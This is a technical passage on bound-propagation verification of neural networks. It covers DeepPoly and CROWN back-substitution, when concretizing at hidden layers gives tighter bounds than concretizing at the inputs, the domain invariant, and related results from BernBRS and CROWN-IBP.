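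### ReLU steps and affine steps

An affine step does not change the expression's value for any input, so it affects the domain loss but not the expression loss. It can reduce the domain loss, as it did for x₇, or increase it, as it did when the upper bound on x₁₃ rose from 4 to 5.

A step back through the ReLUs, by contrast, leaves the concretized bound unchanged. Suppose an unstable neuron has pre-activation in [l, u] and coefficient c in an upper bound. If c is positive, concretizing at the post-activation contributes c·u. Substituting the upper line also contributes c·u, because the line's largest value on the interval is u. If c is negative, the substitution uses the lower line αx, whose smallest value is αl. Singh and colleagues record αl as the lower end of the post-activation interval, so the contribution is c·αl either way. The contributions of stable neurons don't change either.

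So with their intervals, a ReLU step never changes the number. Any increase in expression loss comes with an equal decrease in domain loss, as happened between (x₅, x₆) and (x₃, x₄) in both tables. A verifier that records 0 as the lower end when α is positive gets a smaller number before the step, and the step can then only raise it or leave it unchanged.

With these lines, back-substitution therefore improves the bound only at affine steps. The ReLU steps make the expression looser, but they are needed to reach the earlier weighted sum, where variables may cancel.

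### When the input region is a ball

The claim that the domain loss vanishes at the inputs assumes that the verifier concretizes over the actual input region. If the region is a Euclidean ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, the sum of all inputs can exceed its value at the center by at most ρ√n. Over the smallest box containing the ball, it can exceed that value by ρn, which is √n times as much. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the factor is 28.

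The dual-norm formula removes this error from the final concretization, but the box may already have affected the expression. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which combines bound propagation with semidefinite programming, examines linear bounds on ReLUs whose inputs lie in a ball centred at zero. Bound propagation finds the tightest linear bound for the box enclosing the ball, but a tighter one exists for the ball itself. According to the paper's analysis, the improvement is at most a factor of √n.

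### The gap between parallel bounds

Albool and Shoukry, in *BernBRS*, derive an exact formula for the distance between an upper and a lower expression when the two lines around each activation function are parallel. For an unstable ReLU, the lines are parallel if the lower slope is α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. The vertical distance between them, called the relaxation width, then equals the upper line's worst error,

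β = −ul/(u − l).

For the interval [−2, 2], α is 0.5 and β is 1. Stable neurons have width 0.

Let U(x) and L(x) be the upper and lower expressions at the inputs. Then

U(x) − L(x) = Σ |λⱼ| βⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the neurons that back-substitution has passed, and λⱼ is the coefficient of neuron j's post-activation just before the verifier replaces it.

The proof traces U and L backwards together, starting from the same coefficients. At each neuron, U takes the upper line and L the lower one if the coefficient is positive, and the reverse if it is negative. Both lines have the same slope, so the coefficients of U and L stay equal while their constants move apart by |λⱼ|βⱼ. Affine steps change both expressions by the same amount. At the inputs, U and L therefore differ only by a constant.

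For x₁₁, keep the intervals from before, so that x₇ is stable and x₈ lies in [−2, 2]. The coefficients of x₉ and x₁₀ are both 1, and those of x₅ and x₆ are 1.5 and 0.5. The widths are 0 for x₉ and 1 for the other three neurons:

1·0 + 1·1 + 1.5·1 + 0.5·1 = 3.

We can confirm this from the expressions U = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 and L = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. x₅, x₆ and x₁₀ have the same width, but x₅ accounts for half of the gap because its coefficient is the largest.

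At each input, the gap is the sum of the two expressions' errors. At (1, 1) the true value of x₁₁ is 5, so U is 0.5 too high and L is 2.5 too low. Neither error can exceed their sum, so the gap also limits the expression loss of either bound. It gives no information about the domain loss, because it compares the two expressions at the same input without maximizing over a box.

Wide intervals do affect the gap through the widths. For the polynomial activation functions that Albool and Shoukry study, the width is at most a constant times the square of the interval's length, so halving the interval cuts the width to about a quarter. For a ReLU on an interval centred at zero, halving the interval only halves the width, for example from 1 on [−2, 2] to 0.5 on [−1, 1].

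If the lines are not parallel, the upper and lower expressions generally have different coefficients, so the gap between them depends on the input. With α = 0, the bounds on x₇ are x₁ + 2 and 0, and the gap ranges from 1 to 3. With parallel lines, the bounds are x₁ + 2 and x₁, and the gap is always 2. But when evaluated over the input intervals, the parallel lines give a lower bound of −1 for x₇, while α = 0 gives the exact minimum, 0.

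## When does substituting further back make the bound worse?

In the example network, the upper bound on x₁₃ rises from 4 to 5 partway through back-substitution and returns to 4 at the inputs. In other networks, the bound at the inputs can be worse than one from a hidden layer.

### A counterexample

The following small network does not come from the literature. Its only input, x, lies in [−1, 2], and its neurons are

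- y = ReLU(x),
- p = ReLU(y + 1) and q = ReLU(2y + 3),
- the output z = p − q + 2.

Since y is never negative, p equals y + 1 and q equals 2y + 3. The output is therefore −y, and its true maximum is 0.

Suppose the verifier has bounded y to [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic then gives [1, 3] for p and [3, 7] for q. The ReLU that computes y is unstable, so the verifier also has to choose a slope α for the lower line. Singh and colleagues try α = 0 and α = 1 and keep the one that gives the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. When x lies in [−1, 2], the areas are 3 and 1.5, so the verifier uses α = 1, which gives the lower bound y ≥ x.

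| Concretized over | Upper bound on z | Number with α = 1 | Number with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | p − q + 2 | 2 | 2 |
| y | −y | 0 | 0 |
| x | −αx | 1 | 0 |

With α = 1, the middle layer gives the best bound. Substituting from (p, q) back to y helps because p and q both grow with y, but their box allows p = 3 and q = 3 together, which would require y to be both 2 and 0. After that step, the expression contains only y, whose interval is exact, so there is no dependency left to recover. The next step can only add expression loss, and it adds 1 because the line y ≥ x lies 1 below the ReLU at x = −1.

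The area rule doesn't account for how the output depends on y. Here y has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound uses the lower line, and it is largest at the end of the interval where the line with α = 1 is least accurate. If the output were +y, the upper bound would not use the lower line.

### The invariant in DeepPoly

DeepPoly gives different numbers for this network because it records [−1, 2] as the interval for y. The recorded intervals have to enclose everything the symbolic bounds allow, a requirement that Singh and colleagues call the domain invariant and write as

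γ(a) ⊆ [l₁, u₁] × … × [lₙ, uₙ],

where a stands for the recorded bounds and γ(a) for the assignments that satisfy the symbolic ones. The lines for y allow y = −1 when x = −1, so the recorded interval has to include −1.

The wider interval affects the next layer. Back-substitution gives y + 1 ≥ x + 1 ≥ 0 and 2y + 3 ≥ 2x + 3 ≥ 1, so p lies in [0, 3] and q in [1, 7]. The three numbers for z become 4, 1 and 1. The sequence no longer rises, but only because the first two numbers are higher than before, while the last is still 1. The verifier has lost the exact bound of 0 it could have had at y.

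The wider interval can also cause a stable neuron to be treated as unstable. A neuron ReLU(y + 0.5) would always be active in this network, but DeepPoly computes the interval [−0.5, 2.5] for its pre-activation.

Singh and colleagues write that it would be incorrect to record 0 as the lower end when the lower line is y ≥ x. However, y does lie in [0, 2] for every input to the network, so bounds computed from that interval are valid. Using it would break their proof of soundness, which covers all assignments in γ(a), including those that no input produces. With y in [0, 2], the verifier would treat ReLU(y + 0.5) as exactly y + 0.5. The assignment x = y = −1 satisfies the symbolic bounds on y, but it makes ReLU(y + 0.5) equal to 0 and y + 0.5 equal to −0.5.

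The proof that DeepPoly preserves the invariant treats each type of layer separately. Sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped activation functions, don't need the wider intervals that ReLUs do. DeepPoly's lower line for them starts on the curve at the left end of the interval and slopes upward, so its smallest value is the function's minimum on the interval. The upper line likewise meets the curve at the right end.

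### Why full substitution is never worse under the invariant

If the invariant holds, concretizing at the inputs gives a bound at least as tight as concretizing at any hidden layer. To prove this for an upper bound, let e₀, …, eₘ be the successive expressions, where eₘ is over the inputs, and let B₀, …, Bₘ be the bounds obtained by concretizing them.

1. Choose an input x* in the region at which eₘ reaches its maximum, Bₘ.
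2. Work forward from x* and give each neuron a value. A weighted sum gets its exact value. An activation gets the value of the line that back-substitution used for it, which is the upper line if its coefficient was positive and the lower line if it was negative. If the coefficient was zero, either line will do.
3. Check that these values satisfy all the symbolic bounds. Each activation equals one of its two lines, so the only possible problem is a lower line that lies above the upper one. This cannot happen while the pre-activation is inside its interval, because there the lines enclose the activation function. The invariant, applied to the neurons that already have values, puts it inside.
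4. By the invariant, the whole assignment lies in the box of every layer.
5. For this assignment, every substitution replaced a neuron with an expression of the same value. So e₀, e₁, …, eₘ all equal Bₘ.
6. Concretizing eₖ takes its maximum over a box that contains the assignment, so Bₖ ≥ Bₘ for every k.

The assignment in the counterexample is x = −1, y = −1, p = 0, q = 1, which makes the output 1. DeepPoly's interval for y contains −1, but the interval [0, 2] does not, so step 4 fails and concretizing at y can give a bound less than 1.

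The assignment given earlier for x₁₁, with x₅ = 2, x₆ = 1 and x₇ = 3, also comes from this construction. It reaches 5.5 although the network never exceeds 5.

The proof requires each neuron to have one value, so back-substitution must replace each neuron with a single line. The bound of 6 on x₁₁ from stored expressions does not meet this requirement. It uses two lines for x₆, and at the input that gives this bound, no single value of x₆ matches both.

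### Back-substitution as a linear program

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, write the bounding problem as a linear program:

maximize e₀, subject to x in the input region and Lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ Uᵢ for every neuron vᵢ,

where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the neuron's lower and upper symbolic bounds. The recorded intervals are not among the constraints, although the verifier used them to build the lines.

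The proof above also shows that when the invariant holds, back-substitution solves this program exactly. Any assignment that satisfies the constraints has e₀ ≤ e₁ ≤ … ≤ eₘ ≤ Bₘ, so the optimum is at most Bₘ. The assignment in the proof satisfies them and reaches Bₘ, so the optimum is Bₘ.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues interpret the backward pass as Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method that removes variables from a system of linear inequalities one at a time. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN as a greedy algorithm for the linear program. The algorithm is greedy because it chooses each neuron's line by the sign of the neuron's coefficient and never revisits the choice.

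When full Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes vᵢ, it keeps the constraint Lᵢ ≤ Uᵢ, which back-substitution drops. This difference can matter only without the invariant, because under the invariant Lᵢ ≤ Uᵢ already holds at every assignment that satisfies the other constraints.

We keep x and y from the counterexample, with y in [0, 2] and the lower line y ≥ x, and set the output to ReLU(3 − y) + r, where r = ReLU(y − 1). The first term is stable and equals 3 − y. The pre-activation of r lies in [−1, 1], so its linear bounds are 0 ≤ r ≤ 0.5y. Back-substitution gives the upper bound 3 − 0.5y, then 3 − 0.5x, which is 3.5 at x = −1. The constraints 0 ≤ r ≤ 0.5y rule out negative values of y, so the linear program's optimum is 3, which is also the true maximum.

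Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, study a linear program that does include the pre-activation intervals as constraints. They prove that CROWN still finds its optimum under three conditions:

- Each neuron has one lower and one upper line.
- CROWN and the linear program use the same lines.
- The verifier uses the same lines for a given neuron every time it bounds a later one.

They call the third condition self-consistency, and the original CROWN satisfies it. When it holds, each interval comes from back-substitution through the same lines that appear as constraints, so those lines already imply the interval and adding it changes nothing. They observe that when self-consistency fails, CROWN and the linear program can give different bounds even with the same lines.

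The equivalence is useful because general solvers scale badly. Lyu, Ko and colleagues gave the solver additional lines per neuron, and it could not finish a single image within 100 minutes on networks with layers of 100 neurons.

### How verifiers break the condition

The invariant fails whenever a verifier records an interval that is tighter than its symbolic bounds imply. A hidden layer may then give a smaller number than the inputs. There are several common ways for this to happen:

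- **Recording 0 after a ReLU.** This is what happens in the counterexample, where the lower line allows negative values.
- **Intersecting with interval arithmetic.** A verifier can compute an interval in two ways and keep the tighter end on each side. For y + 1, back-substitution with α = 1 gives [0, 3], while interval arithmetic from y in [0, 2] gives [1, 3]. With the second interval, the upper bound on −(y + 1) is −1 before any substitution and 0 at the input.
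- **Taking intervals from an exact solver.** In the example network the true range of x₇ is [0, 2], but the symbolic bounds only imply [0, 3]. If the verifier records [0, 2], concretizing x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 gives 5, the true maximum of x₁₁. Substituting back to the inputs still gives 5.5.
- **Splitting into cases.** Complete verifiers often treat the two signs of an unstable neuron's pre-activation as separate cases. In the case x₄ ≥ 0, the verifier records [0, 2] for x₄ and uses x₆ = x₄. The upper bound on −x₆ is then 0 over x₆ and over x₄. At the inputs it is 2, because the input box still contains the point (−1, 1), where x₄ would be −2.
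- **Using different lines for different bounds.** Suppose the verifier bounds y + 1 with α = 0, which gives [1, 3], and then bounds the output with α = 1. The first interval no longer follows from the lines in the second pass. A verifier that optimizes α separately for each neuron does this routinely.

All of these intervals are valid, and each is tighter than the one it replaces. Widening them to restore the invariant would discard information that later ReLUs can use. The verifier can keep them and compare the bounds from concretizing at several layers.

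An interval that is wider than the symbolic bounds imply does not break the invariant. This matters for methods that compute their intervals separately, such as CROWN-IBP from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). CROWN-IBP computes intervals in a forward pass using interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic layer by layer, and then runs a CROWN-style backward pass. The IBP intervals are often wider than those from back-substitution. With positive lower slopes they can also be tighter, as for y + 1 above, and then the condition fails.

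A broken invariant can even make a tighter line give a looser bound. In the counterexample with y in [0, 2], the pre-activation of p lies in [1, 3], so the constant 1 and the exact expression y + 1 are both valid lower bounds on p. The exact expression is at least as tight everywhere on the interval. For an upper bound on −p, the constant gives −1, while the exact expression gives −y − 1. Substituting the lower line y ≥ x turns this into −x − 1, which is 0 at x = −1. This bound is looser because the substitution lets y fall to −1, below its known minimum of 0.

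Lyu, Ko and colleagues report seeing cases where substituting further back makes the bound worse, and prove that these cannot occur under self-consistency. Their proof uses the linear program, where tighter lines shrink the set of assignments that satisfy the constraints, so the maximum over that set cannot increase.

### Rises that the invariant does not prevent

The proof compares the last number with each earlier one, but does not establish the order of the earlier numbers. The upper bound on x₉ in the example network shows how they can be ordered. DeepPoly's invariant holds there, and x₇ is stable, so the pass begins with the exact equation x₉ = x₇.

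| Concretized over | Upper bound on x₉ | Number |
|---|---|---|
| x₇ | x₇ | 3 |
| x₅, x₆ | x₅ + x₆ | 4 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 | 4 |
| x₁, x₂ | x₁ + 2 | 3 |

The first step back raises the number because the box for x₅ and x₆ contains the point (2, 2), which the weights map to x₇ = 4, outside the recorded interval [0, 3]. An affine step can raise the number only if the earlier box contains a point that the weights map outside the later one. This never happens with intervals from interval arithmetic, because each interval covers everything the weights can produce from the previous box. The number rises here because the recorded interval for x₇ is tighter than the one interval arithmetic would give.

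The last step only recovers the bound the verifier had already computed for x₇. Stopping at either of the two layers in between would give a worse bound than not substituting at all.

### Comparison with interval arithmetic

The invariant does not guarantee that DeepPoly or CROWN gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic, which records different intervals. For −p in the counterexample, interval arithmetic puts y in [0, 2] and p in [1, 3], so its upper bound on −p is −1, which is exact. DeepPoly with α = 1 puts p in [0, 3] and gives an upper bound of 0 at every layer. Full substitution is no worse than stopping early here, but both are worse than interval arithmetic.

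Something similar happens on much larger networks. CROWN often gives very loose bounds on networks trained with IBP. IBP training penalizes a network when interval arithmetic gives poor bounds on its outputs. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) trace the loose bounds to CROWN's lower slopes in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*.

They first prove that interval arithmetic is a special case of CROWN with horizontal lines. For a ReLU on [l, u], the lower line is the constant ReLU(l) and the upper line is the constant ReLU(u). Both slopes are zero, so the first step back through the activations removes every variable from the expression. This leaves the number interval arithmetic gives, and further steps can't change it.

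Lyu, Guo and colleagues then compare these constants with their "tight strategy", which uses the usual sloped upper line and α = 0 for every unstable ReLU. On the neuron's interval, the sloped upper line is never above the constant u, and the lower line is the same constant 0. Stable neurons get their exact expressions. With these lines, they prove that CROWN's bounds on the output are at least as tight as those from interval arithmetic.

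For CROWN-IBP, the same conclusion follows from watching the numbers during one backward pass:

1. The first number, taken over the last hidden layer's post-activations, is the interval arithmetic bound itself.
2. A step back through the ReLUs leaves the number unchanged, because with α = 0 both the lower line and the recorded interval of an unstable neuron have the minimum 0.
3. An affine step cannot raise the number, because interval arithmetic's intervals contain everything the weights can produce from the previous box.

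So the last number is at most the first. With α = 1, the second step of the argument fails because the lower line can reach down to l, while the recorded interval stops at 0. This raised the bound on z from 0 to 1.

The published proof, in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, is more general. It requires that back-substituting each hidden neuron through the chosen lines gives bounds at least as tight as its recorded interval. This is the counterpart of DeepPoly's invariant for pre-activations. If a set of lines meets this condition, replacing them with tighter ones cannot loosen the output bounds, however the intervals were computed. The constant lines meet the condition with equality when the intervals come from interval arithmetic.

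For full CROWN, the proof proceeds layer by layer. Tighter intervals in one layer give tighter lines, which give tighter intervals in the next. The proof relies on keeping α = 0. By default, however, CROWN chooses α adaptively. Like DeepPoly's area rule, it uses α = 0 when |l| is larger than u and α = 1 when |l| is smaller. A tighter interval can then make a bound worse. If x in the counterexample were a hidden neuron with the recorded interval [−3, 2], CROWN would use α = 0 and get an upper bound of 0 on −y. Tightening the interval to [−1, 2] would change α to 1 and raise the upper bound to 1.

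Lyu, Guo and colleagues tested both strategies on an IBP-trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images. They compared interval arithmetic with CROWN-IBP, linear bound propagation (LBP) and CROWN-LBP. LBP stores linear bounds for every neuron in terms of the inputs, much like the stored expressions for x₇ and x₈ earlier, and builds the next layer's bounds from them. CROWN-LBP takes its hidden intervals from LBP and runs a full backward pass only for the output.

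In the table, the verified error is the percentage of images for which the method could not prove that the network predicts the correct label over the whole input region. The margin is the average lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and the other scores, so higher is better.

| Method | Verified error, adaptive | Margin, adaptive | Verified error, α = 0 | Margin, α = 0 |
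|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 70.10% | 2.125 | 70.10% | 2.125 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | −12.0 | 70.01% | 2.152 |
| LBP | 100% | about −246,000 | 70.05% | 2.128 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | about −152,000 | 69.98% | 2.152 |

Interval arithmetic uses no sloped lines, so its results are the same in both settings. With the adaptive strategy, all three other methods do worse than interval arithmetic. With α = 0 they do slightly better, as the theorem predicts.

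The difference between −12 and −246,000 probably comes from the hidden layers' intervals. CROWN-IBP computes them with interval arithmetic, so the poor slopes affect only its final pass. LBP and CROWN-LBP compute them with the adaptive slopes, so errors in one layer can widen the intervals in the next. Full CROWN is missing from the comparison because it needed more than 12 GB of GPU memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

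The improvements with α = 0 are small because most neurons in the IBP-trained network are always inactive, and every method uses the constant 0 for those neurons. Lyu, Guo and colleagues found that more than 95% of neurons in a normally trained network were unstable, and that CROWN and LBP gave bounds several orders of magnitude tighter than interval arithmetic on that network.

One pair of their results seems to contradict the theorem. For an IBP-trained ReLU network on MNIST, they list a verified error of 14.80% for interval arithmetic and 16.13% for CROWN-LBP with α = 0. The two figures probably belong to different networks, because for the corresponding CIFAR-10 results they say they copied the interval arithmetic figures from earlier papers and computed the CROWN-LBP figures on networks they had retrained.

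Although only α = 0 comes with the theorem's guarantee, it does not always give the tightest bounds. Lyu, Guo and colleagues found that the adaptive strategy usually gave tighter bounds on a normally trained MNIST classifier.

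## Which layer's number should a verifier keep?

A verifier can concretize at every layer and keep the smallest upper bound and the largest lower bound, so it does not have to predict which layer will give the best bound. If it substitutes back to the inputs anyway, the extra work is negligible.

The rule is sound because every Bₖ is a valid upper bound for every input in the region, so the smallest one is too.

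The layer that gives the tightest bound can differ between neurons, and between the upper and lower bounds of one neuron. A verifier that processes a whole layer at once therefore keeps the tightest lower and upper bounds found so far for each neuron, and replaces either one when a back-substitution step gives a tighter bound.

For ReLU networks, the verifier can skip half of the evaluations. Substituting back through a ReLU layer never tightens the bound, so the verifier only needs to evaluate it over the intervals of the post-activations and the inputs.

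### A guarantee against interval arithmetic

Full back-substitution can give looser bounds than interval arithmetic when the lower slopes are badly chosen. Keeping the tightest bound over all layers always gives a result at least as tight as interval arithmetic, provided that the verifier replaces any negative bound recorded for a ReLU's output with 0.

The first number in every pass comes from inserting the previous layer's intervals into the neuron's own definition, as interval arithmetic does. The two methods agree in the first hidden layer. If every interval up to some layer is at least as tight as the one from interval arithmetic, then so is the first number for each neuron in the next layer, and the rule never keeps a looser one. By induction, every interval in the network is at least as tight as the one from interval arithmetic, whatever the slopes.

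On the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Lyu, Guo and colleagues, the rule would have lowered the verified error of CROWN-IBP with adaptive slopes from 85.66% to at most 70.10%, the verified error obtained with interval arithmetic. The average margin would have risen from −12.0 to at least 2.125.

### The bounding procedure in BernBRS

BernBRS, the verifier for polynomial activation functions, works backward from a requirement on the outputs y, written Hy ≤ h, to find the inputs that satisfy it. It divides the inputs into patterns. Each pattern has an input box and an interval for every hidden pre-activation, and it covers the inputs in the box whose pre-activations all stay within those intervals.

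*BernBRS* bounds one pattern as follows:

1. Run interval arithmetic forward from the input box, and intersect each pre-activation's interval with the one in the pattern. If an interval comes out empty, no input belongs to the pattern, and the verifier discards it.
2. From the second hidden layer on, back-substitute each neuron, concretize at every layer, and intersect the best bounds with the interval from step 1. Build the neuron's two parallel lines on the result before moving to the next layer.
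3. Back-substitute each row of Hy through these lines and again keep the tightest numbers from all layers.
4. If the lower bound of some row exceeds its entry in h, discard the pattern. If every upper bound is at most its entry in h, accept the whole pattern.

If step 4 is inconclusive, BernBRS can split the pattern on an input or on hidden neurons. Albool and Shoukry say they keep the tightest bound over all layers because of the hidden-neuron splits.

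A limit on a deep neuron narrows the interval on which the verifier builds the neuron's lines, so the lines fit more closely. It also shrinks the box of the neuron's layer, but a bound concretized at the inputs doesn't use that box.

### A split on a deep neuron

We can add to the example network a neuron t = x₇², whose activation function is a polynomial. The recorded interval for x₇ is [0, 3], and the upper line for the square there is 3x₇. If the search splits this interval in half, the upper line for the piece with x₇ in [0, 1.5] is 1.5x₇.

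| Concretized over | Upper bound on t before the split | Number | Upper bound on t for x₇ ≤ 1.5 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 9 | t | 2.25 |
| x₇ | 3x₇ | 9 | 1.5x₇ | 2.25 |
| x₅, x₆ | 3x₅ + 3x₆ | 12 | 1.5x₅ + 1.5x₆ | 6 |
| x₃, x₄ | 1.5x₃ + 1.5x₄ + 6 | 12 | 0.75x₃ + 0.75x₄ + 3 | 6 |
| x₁, x₂ | 3x₁ + 6 | 9 | 1.5x₁ + 3 | 4.5 |

Before the split, concretizing at the inputs gives as tight an upper bound on t as concretizing at any other layer. After the split, it gives 4.5, while concretizing at x₇ gives 2.25, the true maximum for this piece. If the requirement is t ≤ 3, a verifier that keeps the smallest upper bound can accept the piece, but one that concretizes only at the inputs cannot.

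Splitting the same neuron again makes the upper bound computed at the inputs worse. For x₇ in [0.75, 1.5], the upper line is 2.25x₇ − 1.125. Concretizing at x₇ still gives 2.25, but back-substituting to the inputs gives 2.25x₁ + 3.375, which has a maximum of 5.625 at x₁ = 1. At that point, back-substitution replaces x₇ with x₁ + 2 = 3, far outside the piece. The new line is closer to the square inside the piece but steeper, so it is higher than the previous line at x₇ = 3.

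BernBRS also uses the limit to derive bounds on earlier neurons, which it calls backward contraction. Here, x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1.5 means that neither x₅ nor x₆ exceeds 1.5, so x₃ and x₄ cannot exceed 1.5 either. Rebuilding the lines for x₅ and x₆ on [−2, 1.5] lowers the input number for the first piece from 4.5 to about 3.86, which is still above 3. The input box does not shrink, because x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 does not rule out any individual value of x₁ or x₂.

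The expression at the inputs is still useful because it can prove the requirement for part of a piece. Here, 1.5x₁ + 3 is at most 3 whenever x₁ ≤ 0, so the requirement holds on that part even without the better number. A number from a hidden layer can only decide a whole pattern, not part of one. BernBRS therefore keeps both, using the numbers to accept or discard whole patterns and the input expressions to split the undecided ones.

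A number computed using a split's limit is also valid only where that limit holds. In a larger network, the region of inputs with x₇ ≤ 1.5 can be complicated to describe. After accepting a pattern, BernBRS repeats the bounding without the limits on the second and later hidden layers. If the requirement still holds, it can record the accepted region as a polytope, a set described by linear inequalities on the inputs. In this example, the repeated bounding gives 9, which fails the requirement, so the accepted region must keep the condition on x₇.

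### What the BernBRS experiments measure

*BernBRS* does not include a run with this rule switched off and everything else unchanged. It also does not count how often the verifier kept a number from a hidden layer.

Albool and Shoukry mainly compare BernBRS with a CROWN-based method that splits only the input box. They ran both methods on image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, and measured how much of the set of satisfying inputs each could certify. The CROWN-based method certified none of the set in any of the 108 runs, although it made a median of 4,095 splits, compared with about 400 for BernBRS. BernBRS certified between 1.8% and 84.5% of the set on average, depending on the dataset and the network. But BernBRS also splits on neurons and contracts its patterns, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from keeping the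 best number.

The benefit probably varies a lot between problems. BernBRS decides where to split by estimating how much each candidate would narrow the gap between the upper and lower expressions. Albool and Shoukry expect input splits to work better when there are few inputs and neuron splits to work better when there are many. In their case study of a simulated robot with 17 inputs, 99.6% of the splits were on inputs, so their stated reason for the rule rarely applied. An image classifier with 784 or 3,072 inputs would be a better test.

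### Sharper boxes for later neurons

Later passes also use the kept numbers as their intervals. In the counterexample with z = p − q + 2 and α = 1, the upper bound on z was 0 when concretized at y and 1 when concretized at the input, so keeping the best number puts z in [−2, 0] instead of the [−2, 1] that comes from concretizing only at the input.

If the next layer applies a ReLU to z, the first interval makes that neuron stable, with an output of exactly 0, while the second leaves it unstable, with the upper line (z + 2)/3. If the next layer instead computes z + 3, concretizing at z gives an upper bound of 3, while substituting back to x gives 3 − x, which has an upper bound of 4. Stopping early gave a tighter bound for z, and because the verifier recorded that bound, stopping early also gives a tighter bound for the later neuron.

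The rule cannot start this process on its own. The input layer gives the best number until something else, such as a split or a ReLU output cut off at 0, supplies a tighter interval than the symbolic bounds imply.

Even with the rule, tighter intervals do not always help. In the previous section, tightening the interval of a hidden neuron x from [−3, 2] to [−1, 2] switched α from 0 to 1 and raised the bound on −y from 0 to 1. The rule fixes this for −y alone, because concretizing at y still gives 0. But suppose the output is v₁ − v₂ − y, where x is exactly linear in the inputs and v₁ and v₂ both compute ReLU(w + 1) for a separate input w in [−1, 1]. The true maximum is again 0.

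The two copies of w cancel after back-substitution to the inputs, so the bound computed over the inputs rises from 0 to 1 as before. Concretizing over v₁, v₂ and y gives 2 in both cases, because their box includes points with v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 0. The best bound over all layers therefore rises from 0 to 1.

### What existing tools do

Descriptions of DeepPoly usually have it concretize once, at the inputs, and Singh, Sarita and colleagues also present it this way in their work on the Neuton compiler. ConstraintFlow, the specification language that Neuton compiles, has separate commands for back-substitution and concretization. `traverse` substitutes backwards until it meets a stopping condition, and `map` can replace each neuron with the lower or upper end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

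That describes the algorithm, but an implementation can evaluate the partial expressions without changing anything else, so the description does not show what the DeepPoly code in ERAN or Marabou, two widely used verifiers, does at hidden layers. The same is largely true of auto_LiRPA, a library for PyTorch networks. Its documentation lists "Backward mode LiRPA bound propagation (CROWN/DeepPoly)" among the supported algorithms, but that name covers both ways of concretizing. The name of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that builds on CROWN, does not show which one it uses either.

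GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, keeps the smallest number over all layers. The poster *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describes it as exactly as precise as DeepPoly and faster on most networks. Theory predicts equal precision when the recorded intervals follow from the symbolic bounds, because no layer then gives a tighter bound than the input layer. This result suggests that keeping the smallest number may often make no difference in a single pass without splits.

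The small worked example from Zelazny and colleagues suggests the same. The network's true maximum output is 6, and they report an upper bound of 6.6, computed at the inputs. Concretizing their intermediate expressions gives 8 both before and after the last activation layer, and 6.6 both before and after the first. No hidden layer gives a tighter bound than the inputs, though the first hidden layer gives an equal one.

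The examples that accompany auto_LiRPA compare the two extremes. They bound the outputs of a small adversarially trained image classifier with interval arithmetic, which always stops at the previous layer, and with methods that substitute backwards, including CROWN. According to the documentation, interval arithmetic usually gives a very loose bound on this network. This is a reason not to stop at the previous layer every time, but it gives little evidence about stopping at the layers in between.

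In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues use intermediate results to check at every step of back-substitution whether ReLU neurons are already stable. They aim to reduce computation without losing precision, not to tighten the final bound.

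## Can concretizing early save time without costing precision?

Concretizing early can save time without losing precision for hidden neurons whose ReLU is stable. Once intermediate bounds show that a neuron's pre-activation never crosses zero, the remaining back-substitution steps cannot change its relaxation, so the verifier can skip them. Some methods skip more steps, but their bounds are looser.

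### Where the time goes

Bounding the hidden neurons takes almost all the time, because there are many of them and each needs its own pass. The number of matrix products grows with the square of the depth, and a network with 20 layers of weights needs 190. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and 10 outputs. Then 171 of the products belong to the hidden layers and take a billion multiplications each. The other 19 belong to the final pass and take 10 million each, because their matrices have only 10 rows. The final pass therefore makes up about 0.1% of the total.

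*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* compares this with the cost of running the network once. With L layers of n neurons, ordinary CROWN takes about Ln times as long, or about 20,000 times as long for the network above.

Zhong, Ta and colleagues ran the CPU version of DeepPoly on a ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers and about 558,000 neurons (*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). Analyzing one image took about 29 hours with a small perturbation (ε = 0.002) and about 41 hours with a larger one (ε = 8/255).

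### When an early number is enough

The lines that bound a ReLU depend on l and u only if the neuron is unstable. For a stable neuron, they are the same whether the interval is [0.1, 2] or [0.1, 50]. So once a bound computed during back-substitution fixes the sign of the neuron's input, further substitution cannot improve the relaxation. If the neuron stays unstable, stopping early can loosen the relaxation, because the upper line changes whenever either end of the interval does.

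For an example, let the network from the earlier sections continue with another ReLU, applied to x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂. The pass for x₁₃ begins like this:

1. Concretizing over x₁₁ and x₁₂ gives [−1, 5.5]. The neuron looks unstable, so the pass continues.
2. One step back, the expression is x₉ + 1, which gives [1, 4]. The neuron is stable and the pass can stop.

The verifier can skip the four remaining steps, two of which go through weight matrices. Skipping them loses no precision in this case, because the full pass also ends at [1, 4].

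Concretizing early usually makes the recorded interval wider. The first concretization for x₇ gives [0, 4], which is enough to show that x₇ is stable, so a verifier that stops there never finds the tighter interval [0, 3]. The wider interval raises the first two values computed for the upper bound on x₁₁ from 6 to 7. The last value stays at 5.5 because the linear bounds are unchanged.

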